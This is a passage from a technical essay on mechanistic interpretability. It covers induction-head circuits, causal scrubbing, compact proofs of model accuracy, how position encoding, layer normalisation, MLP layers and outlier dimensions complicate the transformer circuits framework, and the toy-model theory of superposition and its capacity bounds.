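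The two researchers also disagreed about which inputs an explanation should cover. Shlegeris doubted that anyone could understand a model without referring to its data, since its internals depend so closely on facts about that data. In the protein analogy, this would mean recording which proteins block which others in practice. Olah preferred the full table of affinities, because one could also use it to predict what happens in unusual conditions. His main reason for doing interpretability is to find out whether models will be safe in situations unlike their training data.

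Olah had also seen a narrow explanation fail. In Anthropic's early days, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and soon found clear patterns. On the full training data, the same components also did other things, which were often their main function.

Shlegeris pointed out that the standard account of induction heads is narrow in the same way, since it describes what the heads do on repeated text, but they may do something else on other text. Olah thought most induction heads mainly perform induction, but based this on informally inspecting many examples. Olah also accepted that some questions require data. For example, the weights that support "keep … in bay" look just like those that support "keep … in mind", and only knowledge of English shows that the first is an error.

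Olah suggested starting with a general account and then restricting it to the inputs that actually occur. This works well for the four-string task. From the tables, we can predict that neither head will write anything on "ABQ", a string that never occurs in the data, and the data show why the heads need such odd scores. The approach is much harder to apply to a real vocabulary, where a researcher needs data even to decide which table entries to look at.

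### A bug in the composition diagram

A software bug distorted the diagram from which Elhage and colleagues concluded that their two-layer model had no significant composition beyond K-composition with the previous-token head.

The diagram used the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For K-composition, the researchers wanted the norm

$$\left\lVert (W_Q^{h_2})^\top W_K^{h_2}\, W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1} \right\rVert_F,$$

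where $h_1$ is the earlier head and $h_2$ the later one. Their software sped up the calculation by moving matrices from one end of the product to the other, which gave, for instance,

$$\left\lVert W_K^{h_2}\, W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1} (W_Q^{h_2})^\top \right\rVert_F.$$

That reordering preserves the nonzero eigenvalues of a product, but it can change the Frobenius norm. A small example shows the difference:

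$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

All the eigenvalues of $AB$ and $BA$ are zero, but the norm of $AB$ is 1 and the norm of $BA$ is 0.

The software had accidentally measured how much the later head's query draws on the same subspace as the information the earlier head moves. This overlap is large in an induction circuit because the query and the moved information both concern a token's identity. The diagram therefore highlighted the induction circuit and hid most other composition.

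In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. But two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The simple circuit is therefore only part of the mechanism, even in the model that Elhage and colleagues used to introduce it. The bug changed no other diagram, so the eigenvalue check and the measurements of how much each path affects the loss are still valid.

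### How much of induction the simple account recovers

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues measured how complete the simple account is in a different two-layer attention-only model, using a method they describe in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. The researcher first states which parts of the model matter for a behaviour and what information each part carries. The method then replaces every activation that, under this hypothesis, could come from a different input without affecting the behaviour. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before. The replacements are real activations from other texts, so they have typical values but carry no information about the current text.

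The companion post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports the experiment. The model had eight heads per layer, two of which were induction heads. The researchers measured its loss on passages of web text that ended in tokens after which induction is often useful. The loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text instead. The score of a hypothesis is the percentage of this 0.053 gap that it recovers.

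The first hypothesis was the textbook mechanism, in which only the keys depend on the first layer, through the previous-token head. It recovered only 35% of the gap, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then revised the hypothesis several times, testing the claims about queries, keys and values both separately and together:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
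|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook mechanism | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute through their average attention to nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For queries, three of those heads count as attending only to the current token; keys as in the 76% version | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
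| As above, but the previous-token head behaves differently in certain contexts | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The highest-scoring hypothesis, at 91%, was not the most informative. It leaves four heads intact without explaining what they do, and a hypothesis that left the whole model intact would score 100%. The 86% version makes a more specific claim about three of the heads. They often attend to earlier copies of the current token, but every copy has the same embedding in the first layer, so this has the same effect as attending to the current token itself. The last version adds that the previous-token head behaves unusually around certain quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and at "to" or a full stop.

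Shlegeris, a co-author of the study, later took the results to show that induction heads are not the simple circuit that many people had claimed. Olah replied that Elhage and colleagues had presented the two-head circuit as the minimal way to build an induction head, and had expected some heads to match longer sequences. The evidence supports both points. Several earlier tokens matter in Redwood's model, as they do in the corrected composition diagram. But the minimal circuit leaves out much of what determines where the heads attend.

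A score of 35% or 89% is harder to interpret, and a few months after publication, a *Causal Scrubbing* co-author admitted being unsure how to do it. The method also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. It can favour an incomplete hypothesis too. If a model contains a useful heuristic and a second circuit that suppresses it, ignoring the second circuit can make the heuristic seem to explain more than it does.

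### From an explanation to a proof

Causal scrubbing measures average performance on sampled texts. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues test an explanation more strictly, by whether it can help prove that a model is accurate across all its possible inputs. They trained 151 attention-only models, each with one layer and one head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. Each model attends most to the largest number and copies it. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

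The proof has two parts: a program that computes a number from a model's weights, and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights. The simplest such program runs the model on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) sequences, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. A good explanation should make a much shorter program possible while keeping the guaranteed accuracy high. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a measure of both accuracy and simplicity.

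Gross and colleagues used the framework's division of the model into paths to prove that the model must be right on a full sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones. These contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases to check therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. The resulting program needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

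To shorten the program further, they relied more heavily on their explanation of the model. For example, larger numbers receive more attention almost regardless of the last number in the sequence, so the program can group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for the group. The best program of this type reduced the number of operations by another factor of about 16, but it guaranteed only 70.2%. Replacing part of the QK circuit with its single strongest pattern lowered the guarantee to 67.5%, and some other shortcuts brought it close to zero.

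The models were no less accurate than before. The guarantees fell because a proof has to allow for the largest possible error from everything it leaves unexplained. Suppose the explained part of a model puts the right answer ahead by 3 logits, and two unexplained parts can each reduce this lead by up to 2. Both reductions might never occur on the same input, but unless the proof rules this out, it has to allow for a loss of 4 and can't guarantee the right answer.

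Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the QK circuit. Its strongest pattern is about 620 times as large as the next, so simplifying the finished table causes only a small error. But when they separately simplified each matrix that makes up the table, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in practice.

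A weak guarantee can therefore result from an incomplete explanation or from an overly pessimistic proof. But the quality of the explanation does seem to matter, since proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for models whose QK circuits were closer to a single pattern. The researchers also had to multiply out the OV circuit in full because they found no way to bound it with less computation, even though "copies the attended number" sounds like a complete description of it.

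### Extending the proofs

Proofs of this kind can help decide between competing explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied small networks without attention that learn to combine two permutations of five objects. Earlier researchers had proposed two algorithms for such networks, but neither was enough to prove a useful guarantee of accuracy. Wu and colleagues found structure that both explanations had missed, and used it to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, three times faster than by brute force.

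Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to an MLP layer. Their transformers add two numbers $a$ and $b$ and give the remainder after division by 59. Previous researchers had established what the MLP layer computes by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons together approximate the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \operatorname{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

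where $c$ is a possible answer, $k$ is one of a few frequencies and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, and the result is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. This explanation allowed them to prove a useful limit on the approximation error without running the layer on every input.

In all these studies, people had to write the proof by hand for each type of model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate this for language models. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of several layers as combinations of one shared set of features. The proof proceeds layer by layer. If the crosscoder's reconstruction is off by at most $\varepsilon_{\ell-1}$ after one layer, the error after the next is at most

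$$\varepsilon_\ell = K_\ell\, \varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell,$$

where $K_\ell$ limits how much the layer can magnify a difference and $\delta_\ell$ is the new error. With a magnification of 3 and a new error of 0.1 in each layer, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and then 4.0. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the researchers obtained meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model.

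Other researchers make the problem easier by proving narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses an automated solver to check whether a circuit and a simple program make the same decisions on a specified set of inputs. If they don't, the solver can return a counterexample. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues start from an observation about a single input, such as which tokens receive the most attention, and prove that it still holds when the input changes by up to a fixed amount.

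## What happens when the omitted parts of a transformer are put back?

Full language models contain several parts that the framework's equations leave out. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results, are the easiest to restore, because ordinary weights can supply them if one dimension of the residual stream always equals 1. Position and layer normalisation complicate the equations more, but researchers can largely account for both. MLP layers and depth are much harder to account for.

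### Position

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. If $e_i$ is the embedding and $p_i$ the position vector, a first-layer attention score (ignoring layer normalisation) becomes

$$(e_i + p_i)^\top W_{QK} (e_j + p_j) = e_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j.$$

The last term lets a head attend by position alone, as a previous-token head does. Heads can also move the position vectors to other tokens, which induction by Q-composition requires.

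Rotary embeddings add nothing to the stream. They rotate pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens:

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j.$$

Suppose one pair of entries rotates by 60° per token, and the query and key point the same way before rotation. That pair contributes 1 to the score at distance 0, 0.5 at distance 1 and −0.5 at distance 2. One matrix per distance therefore replaces the single matrix $W_{QK}$. The equations remain exact, but a model with a 2,048-token context has 2,048 QK tables per head.

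### Layer normalisation

For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, layer normalisation computes $\gamma \odot (x-\mu)/\sigma + \beta$, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix $P = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. If the next layer multiplies the result by $W$, then

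$$W\,\text{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\big(W \operatorname{diag}(\gamma)\, P\big)\, x + W\beta.$$

The matrix in brackets and the constant $W\beta$ can replace the original weights and biases, which leaves only the divisor $\sigma(x)$. RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the mean subtraction but still has the same kind of divisor.

The divisor in layer normalisation rescales every path through a given normalisation step by the same factor, so it doesn't change their relative sizes. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that paths through different layers are hard to compare because their divisors differ.

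Researchers usually treat layer normalisation's divisor as a constant. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) tested whether a model can work with constant divisors. Making every divisor in GPT-2 small constant at once broke the model irreparably, but doing so one at a time, with some further training after each, worked. The best model produced this way had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept layer normalisation. On a second dataset the difference was 0.05, which Heimersheim roughly equates to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

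Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. The table gives the increase in loss over the best version that keeps layer normalisation. They did the extra training on OpenWebText. The filtered Pile leaves out texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | OpenWebText | The Pile, filtered | The Pile, unfiltered |
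|---|---|---|---|
| Small (124 million parameters) | 0.067 | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| Medium | 0.025 | 0.096 | 0.142 |
| Large | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.218 |
| XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 128 |

The very large figure for XL comes from a few sequences on which its predictions are extremely overconfident. XL's median loss on the unfiltered data is 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. Longer training did not close the smaller gaps.

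Researchers can use these models to measure how much error the constant divisor causes in an ordinary model. To estimate a head's direct effect on the logits, they multiply its output by the unembedding matrix and keep the divisor from the original run. To get the true direct effect, they must subtract the head's output and recalculate the divisor. In the original GPT-2 small, the estimate was off by 49% of the average true effect. Without layer normalisation, the estimate is exact because the divisor never changes. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of many activation patches at once. Removing layer normalisation did not make it more accurate, so most of its error probably comes from other nonlinear parts.

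A model may use layer normalisation even if it can learn to do without it. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium contains "confidence neurons", which have large weights but affect all logits about equally. They raise the divisor in the final layer normalisation, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less certain. Removing these neurons increases the original model's loss but has no effect on the version without layer normalisation, which is also more confident overall. An analysis that treats the divisor as fixed would therefore miss what these neurons do.

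Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, explain that removing the last normalisation step lets a model reduce its loss on tokens it already gets right by making all its logits larger. The step normally cancels changes in the scale of the final residual vector, so doubling that vector leaves the logits unchanged. In their experiments, gradually removing the other normalisation steps while training models of up to 30 million parameters raised the loss by only 0.7–1.5%.

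The omission of layer normalisation can therefore be repaired, at least in models the size of GPT-2. But the repair produces a different model, and Heimersheim points out that findings about the new model may not apply to the original.

### MLP layers

Attention becomes linear once its pattern is frozen, but an MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs. Suppose one path contributes 2 to that sum and another contributes −1.5. With ReLU, the neuron outputs 0.5. Applying ReLU to each path separately would give 2 + 0 = 2. The neuron's output does not split into one part per path, because the effect of each path depends on the other.

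Path expansion does work on either side of the nonlinearity. In a model with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, the neurons at position $i$ receive

$$W_I W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_I W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j,$$

where $W_I$ is the MLP's input matrix. This shows how much each token excites each neuron, either directly or through a head. Multiplying the unembedding by the MLP's output matrix shows how each neuron affects the logits. To connect the two, a researcher has to understand the neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things, or replace the layer with a transcoder, a second network that imitates it through sparse features.

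One could also hold each neuron's multiplier fixed for a given input. ReLU multiplies a neuron's input by 0 or 1, and GELU, the smoother function GPT-2 uses, multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. With the multipliers fixed, each neuron acts like a tiny attention head that reads only from its own position. The expansion is then exact for that input, but it does not explain why the multipliers take those values. It also has many terms, because GPT-2 small has 3,072 such neurons in every layer.

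MLP layers hold two-thirds of each layer's parameters ($8d^2$, against $4d^2$ for attention, where $d$ is the dimension of the residual stream), but omitting them leaves out more than that share suggests, because attention heads also use the output of earlier MLP layers. Suppose an MLP layer adds "Rome" to the vector at "Colosseum", and a later head moves this information to the end of the sentence. The head's OV circuit, written in terms of tokens, describes only what the head does with the original embedding of "Colosseum". The circuit may contain no link to "Rome", even if the head's main function is to move information about the city.

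*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* uses the same nonlinearities to argue against drawing conclusions from the stream's additive structure. If a researcher adds a vector at one layer, every later layer may respond nonlinearly, so the architecture does not guarantee a predictable change in the output. Such interventions often work anyway, but that is an empirical result. The essay goes too far in denying that MLP layers write linearly to the stream. Its equation places a normalisation step after each MLP, but GPT-2 has that step before the MLP, so each neuron's output does enter the stream linearly.

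### The number of paths

Depth is a problem even without MLP layers. With attention frozen, $L$ layers of $H$ heads give $(1+H)^L$ paths, hence the 23 trillion in an attention-only model with the shape of GPT-2 small. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, count $\binom{L}{l} H^l$ paths that pass through exactly $l$ heads. For that model, some of the counts are:

| Heads on the path | Number of paths |
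|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| 11 | 8.9 trillion |
| 12 | 8.9 trillion |

More than three quarters of the paths pass through 11 or 12 heads, while fewer than 10,000 pass through at most two. Whether path expansion is practical therefore depends on how much the long paths matter.

Dong and colleagues argue that networks rely mostly on short paths. Attention averages vectors from different positions. They prove that, under certain limits on the weights, repeated attention without skip connections or MLP layers makes the vectors at all positions identical extremely quickly. Long paths should therefore carry little information that distinguishes tokens. But this speed depends on each layer calculating its attention from vectors that are already similar. Skip connections keep the vectors different in a real transformer, so the proof does not show how much long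 paths contribute in one.

The term importance analysis that Elhage and colleagues used on their two-layer model could measure how much paths of each length reduce the loss, without listing the paths. This would take only about a dozen runs for a 12-layer attention-only model, but it wouldn't show which individual paths matter.

Unfreezing attention makes the count much larger. A single attention score in the last layer has a term for every pair of one path into the query and one path into the key, which gives $13^{11} \times 13^{11}$, or about $3 \times 10^{24}$. If attention stays frozen but each MLP neuron counts as a separate route, GPT-2 small has about $10^{55}$ paths.

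### Outlier dimensions

The framework also implies that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so its individual coordinates have no special significance. For any rotation $R$, one can rotate everything that layers write to the stream and undo the rotation whenever they read from it. The model's output stays the same because $(WR^\top)(Rx) = Wx$. The learned weights $\gamma$ in layer normalisation do single out coordinates, but folding them into the next matrix removes this effect.

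Trained models nevertheless contain outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with values up to 20 times as large as any other. If features pointed in random directions, a large feature would spread across all the coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. It was far above 3 in the trained model and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

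Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then tested several explanations for the outliers. Changing the normalisation so that it treats all coordinates alike did not remove them. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so the model did not depend on how computers round numbers in particular coordinates. A model trained with a different random rotation around every layer performed just as well, and its outliers almost disappeared. They therefore suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, but had not tested it directly.

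Adam divides the update to each weight by the size of that weight's recent gradients, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. For a gradient of (3, 1), its first step is about equally large in both coordinates. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along one of them, Adam steps along the gradient. Ordinary gradient descent moves in the same direction with either set of axes.

Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before scaling them, which kept kurtosis close to 3 with no loss of performance. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life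 Cycle of a Massive Activation*, cite some evidence from a larger model, a 1.4-billion-parameter one that another group trained with a different optimiser and that lacked the usual outliers. In their own comparison of three training runs of one architecture, the runs had no overlap among their three largest coordinates at the token with the strongest outliers. One would expect this if the architecture favours no coordinate and chance determines which ones become large during training.

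Adam may explain why large values line up with coordinates, but not why they are large. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models use them to control normalisation. Suppose 767 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 100. RMSNorm divides all of them by about 3.7, so the outlier shrinks everything else. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which can be as small as 0.006 for an outlier, and this removes most of the outlier after it has set the scale. When Qiu and colleagues capped activations at 100 in a model with 2 billion parameters, training failed. A cap of 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006.

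The rotation argument is therefore correct, and *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses it to remove outliers from large language models without changing the models' output. But we can't use the argument to predict which coordinates a trained model will use. Outliers also make it riskier to treat the divisor as fixed, because their main function may be to change it.

### Newer architectures

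Many newer models save memory by letting several heads share keys and values. For a head $h$ in group $g$, the two matrices become

$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^g, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^g.$$

All the framework's identities still hold. Heads in the same group can attend to different tokens and write different things, but they read the same values from each token.

Gates inside attention change more. Qiu and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next model multiplies attention outputs by such a gate. If the gate depends on the current token and scales each of a head's dimensions separately, the OV matrix becomes $W_O \operatorname{diag}(g(x_i))\, W_V$. The effect of an attended token then depends on the current token, so a single head could support "keep in mind" without also supporting "keep at mind".

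Gated MLP layers, which Llama 3 uses, compute

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\operatorname{swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big),$$

where swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. Each neuron multiplies two different readings of the stream. Even if we replaced swish with a linear function, the output would contain a term for every pair of paths.

In a mixture of experts, a small network called a router selects a few of many MLP layers for each token:

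$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{selected}} r_e(x)\, \text{MLP}_e(x).$$

Here $r_e(x)$ is the weight that the router gives to expert $e$. A path through an expert exists only when the router selects that expert, and a small change in $x$ can switch the selection. If the selection and the values of $r_e(x)$ are held fixed, the layer is a weighted sum of ordinary MLP layers and has all their difficulties. A full explanation must also cover the router. Virtual weights can help explain the router's input, since multiplying a head's output weights by the router's input weights shows which experts the head's output makes more likely to be selected.

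## What does the superposition theory assume and predict?

Path expansion stops at the MLP layers, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Superposition, in which features share dimensions, would explain these polysemantic neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that superposition occurs in small networks trained on artificial data with certain properties.

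### Features as directions

The theory starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which consists of two claims. The first is that researchers can break a network's activations down into features that make sense independently of each other. The second is that each feature has its own direction in activation space. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and direction $W_i$, the activation vector is

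$$h = \sum_i x_i W_i = Wx.$$

A feature may itself be a complicated function of the text. Only the step from feature strengths to activations has to be linear.

Word embeddings provide some evidence that features are represented linearly. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Linear features would also suit the architecture, because each layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, which lets a neuron pick up a linearly represented feature in a single step. But neither point shows that all features are linear. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, cites studies of language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because whether a representation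 is linear depends on what one counts as a feature.

A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with $m$. Superposition uses these extra directions, but this causes interference, because reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of any other active feature that overlaps it. This interference is rare if features are rarely active.

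### The toy model

The toy model compresses a list of $n$ feature strengths into $m$ numbers and then tries to recover the list. Each strength $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The entry of $W^\top W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the overlap $W_i \cdot W_j$, which determines how much feature $j$ leaks into the readout of feature $i$. A negative bias $b$ can cut off small leaks. Training minimises the weighted error

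$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ stands for how much the feature would help a real network reduce its loss.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and five dimensions, and made each feature 30% less important than the one before. When all features were always active, the model represented the five most important in a dimension each and dropped the other 15. As sparsity increased, it represented more features by overlapping them, and the less important features overlapped first. A version without the ReLU always represented only the top five.

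The loss of the version without the ReLU explains the difference. It is roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum falls as the model represents more features, and the second rises as those features overlap. Without a ReLU, interference from an extra feature always raises the second sum by at least as much as representing the feature lowers the first. Adding a ReLU prevents negative interference from increasing the loss when only one feature is active.

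### Three features in two dimensions

Shi and colleagues work through a case with three features whose directions have length 1 and lie 120° apart. Each pair overlaps by −0.5, so with zero bias

$$W^\top W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the matrix gives (1, −0.5, −0.5). The ReLU sets the negative entries to zero and returns (1, 0, 0), which matches the input. If the first two are both active at strength 1, the matrix gives (0.5, 0.5, −1), and the model returns each at half its true strength. If all three are active at strength 1, their directions cancel and $h$ is zero, just as when nothing is active, so no decoder could tell these two inputs apart.

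When two features are active, by contrast, a decoder could still recover both strengths by searching for the combination that produced the point, because every point in the plane corresponds to exactly one combination of at most two of the three features. The simple ReLU readout does not recover both strengths.

Whether the triangle is worth using depends on how often features are active. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability $p$, always at strength 1, and all three are equally important. The model could keep two features and drop the third, which gives an average error of $p$. It could give one feature its own dimension and point the other two in opposite directions along the second dimension, which gives an error of $2p^2$. Or it could use the triangle, which gives an error of $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$.

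| Probability that a feature is active | Drop one feature | One opposite pair | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | **0.80** | 1.28 | 1.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | **0.32** | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.0050 | **0.0039** |

Dropping a feature is best when $p$ is above one half, the opposite pair is best between one third and one half, and the triangle is best below one third. A trained model can also adjust its bias and the lengths of its vectors, which shifts these thresholds.

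### Sharp transitions and regular shapes

Elhage and colleagues observed similar switches in trained models. With two features and one dimension, they varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature and trained ten models at each setting. The second feature was either absent, overlapping with the first, or alone in the dimension. The outcome changed abruptly between these three, which they call a phase change. The best arrangement switches where the loss curves of two arrangements cross, as in the three-feature example.

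They also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. In the triangle, this gives $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$. In models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions that correspond to regular shapes, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/4 for tetrahedra. The researchers found this almost "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly a quirk of their model. Later work supports that suspicion. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model with a different loss that tends to put many features into one large shared block.

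Correlations between features also change the arrangement. Features that always occur together get separate dimensions if there is room. With less room they lie side by side, and with even less they merge into one direction that represents their combination. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions.

These results suggest that in real networks, rare and unimportant features should overlap the most, and features that often occur together should interfere less than those that rarely do. A network should also make more errors when an unusual combination of features occurs. Testing these predictions requires knowing what the features are.

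### What the toy model takes for granted

The experimenters built most of the theory's assumptions into the toy model:

| Assumption | How it enters the toy model |
|---|---|
| Features exist | Each entry of $x$ is a feature by definition |
| Features are linear directions | The equation $h = Wx$ allows nothing else |
| Features are sparse | The experimenters choose $S$ |
| There are more features than dimensions | The experimenters choose $n$ and $m$ |
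| Features are roughly independent | The main experiments generate them independently, while others add correlations |
| Features differ in importance | The experimenters choose each $I_i$ |
| The experimenters know the features | They generate the features and can read each direction from $W$ |

The toy model therefore can't test whether these assumptions hold in language models. Varying the sparsity or adding correlations shows what would follow if language had features of that kind, but not whether it does. The experiments do show that ordinary training finds overlapping arrangements when these reduce the loss, which wasn't guaranteed.

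The theory assumes that features exist, but there is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as any function of the input, but this would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". Defining them as concepts that people understand would exclude anything a network discovers that people have not. They settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

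Knowing the features in advance also makes the toy model much easier to study than a language model. Shi and colleagues distinguish between finding the features' directions and recovering the features' strengths once the directions are known. Different sets of directions can reproduce the same activations, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a method has found the right ones. Sparse autoencoders face this problem because they try to learn the directions from activations.

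The toy model's task is also different, since it only has to reproduce its input, while a language model must compute new features and predict the next token. Elhage and colleagues also trained a small network to compute the absolute values of more features than it had neurons, so at least some computation is possible in superposition. They still considered it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

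### How many features can fit

That almost perpendicular directions are so plentiful does not settle how many features a layer can use, since several features are usually active at once and their leaks add up. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions, $h = Wx$. Linear accessibility means that a fixed probe vector $b_i$ can read each feature from the activations with a small error:

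$$\lvert b_i \cdot h - x_i \rvert < \varepsilon.$$

Suppose at most $k$ of the $n$ features are active at once, each with a strength between −1 and 1. If the decoder can be nonlinear, classical results from compressed sensing (the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) show that the number of dimensions needed is at most about

$$m = O\!\left(k \log \tfrac{n}{k}\right),$$

where $O$ means up to a constant factor. The decoder searches for the combination of features with the smallest total strength that would produce the observed activations. A neuron can't do this in one step.

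Linear probes need more room. If no two directions overlap by more than $\mu$, the total leak into a feature is at most $k\mu$, so it is enough to keep $\mu$ below $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions achieve this with

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{k^2 \log n}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

dimensions. Garg and colleagues also proved that no choice of directions and probes can do much better, since for a fixed error the width must be at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{n}{k}$. Shi and colleagues give the conditions for this lower bound: the permitted error is below one half, and $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$.

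According to the constants in the proof, about 22,000 dimensions are enough for a million features with ten active at once and an error below 0.5. Raising the number of features to a trillion doubles the sufficient width to about 44,000, while keeping a million features but allowing 20 to be active at once quadruples it to about 88,000. The sufficient width therefore depends far more on the number of features active at once than on the total number.

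Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a ReLU to the probes does not substantially improve on the linear limit. This is compatible with the toy model, in which the ReLU is essential, because their theorem requires the readout to work for every allowed combination of features, while the toy model minimises average error. For example, two features might point in opposite directions along one dimension, each active with probability 0.05 at strength 1. A ReLU readout then explains about 95% of each feature's variance, because it fails only when both are active. The best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the features are.

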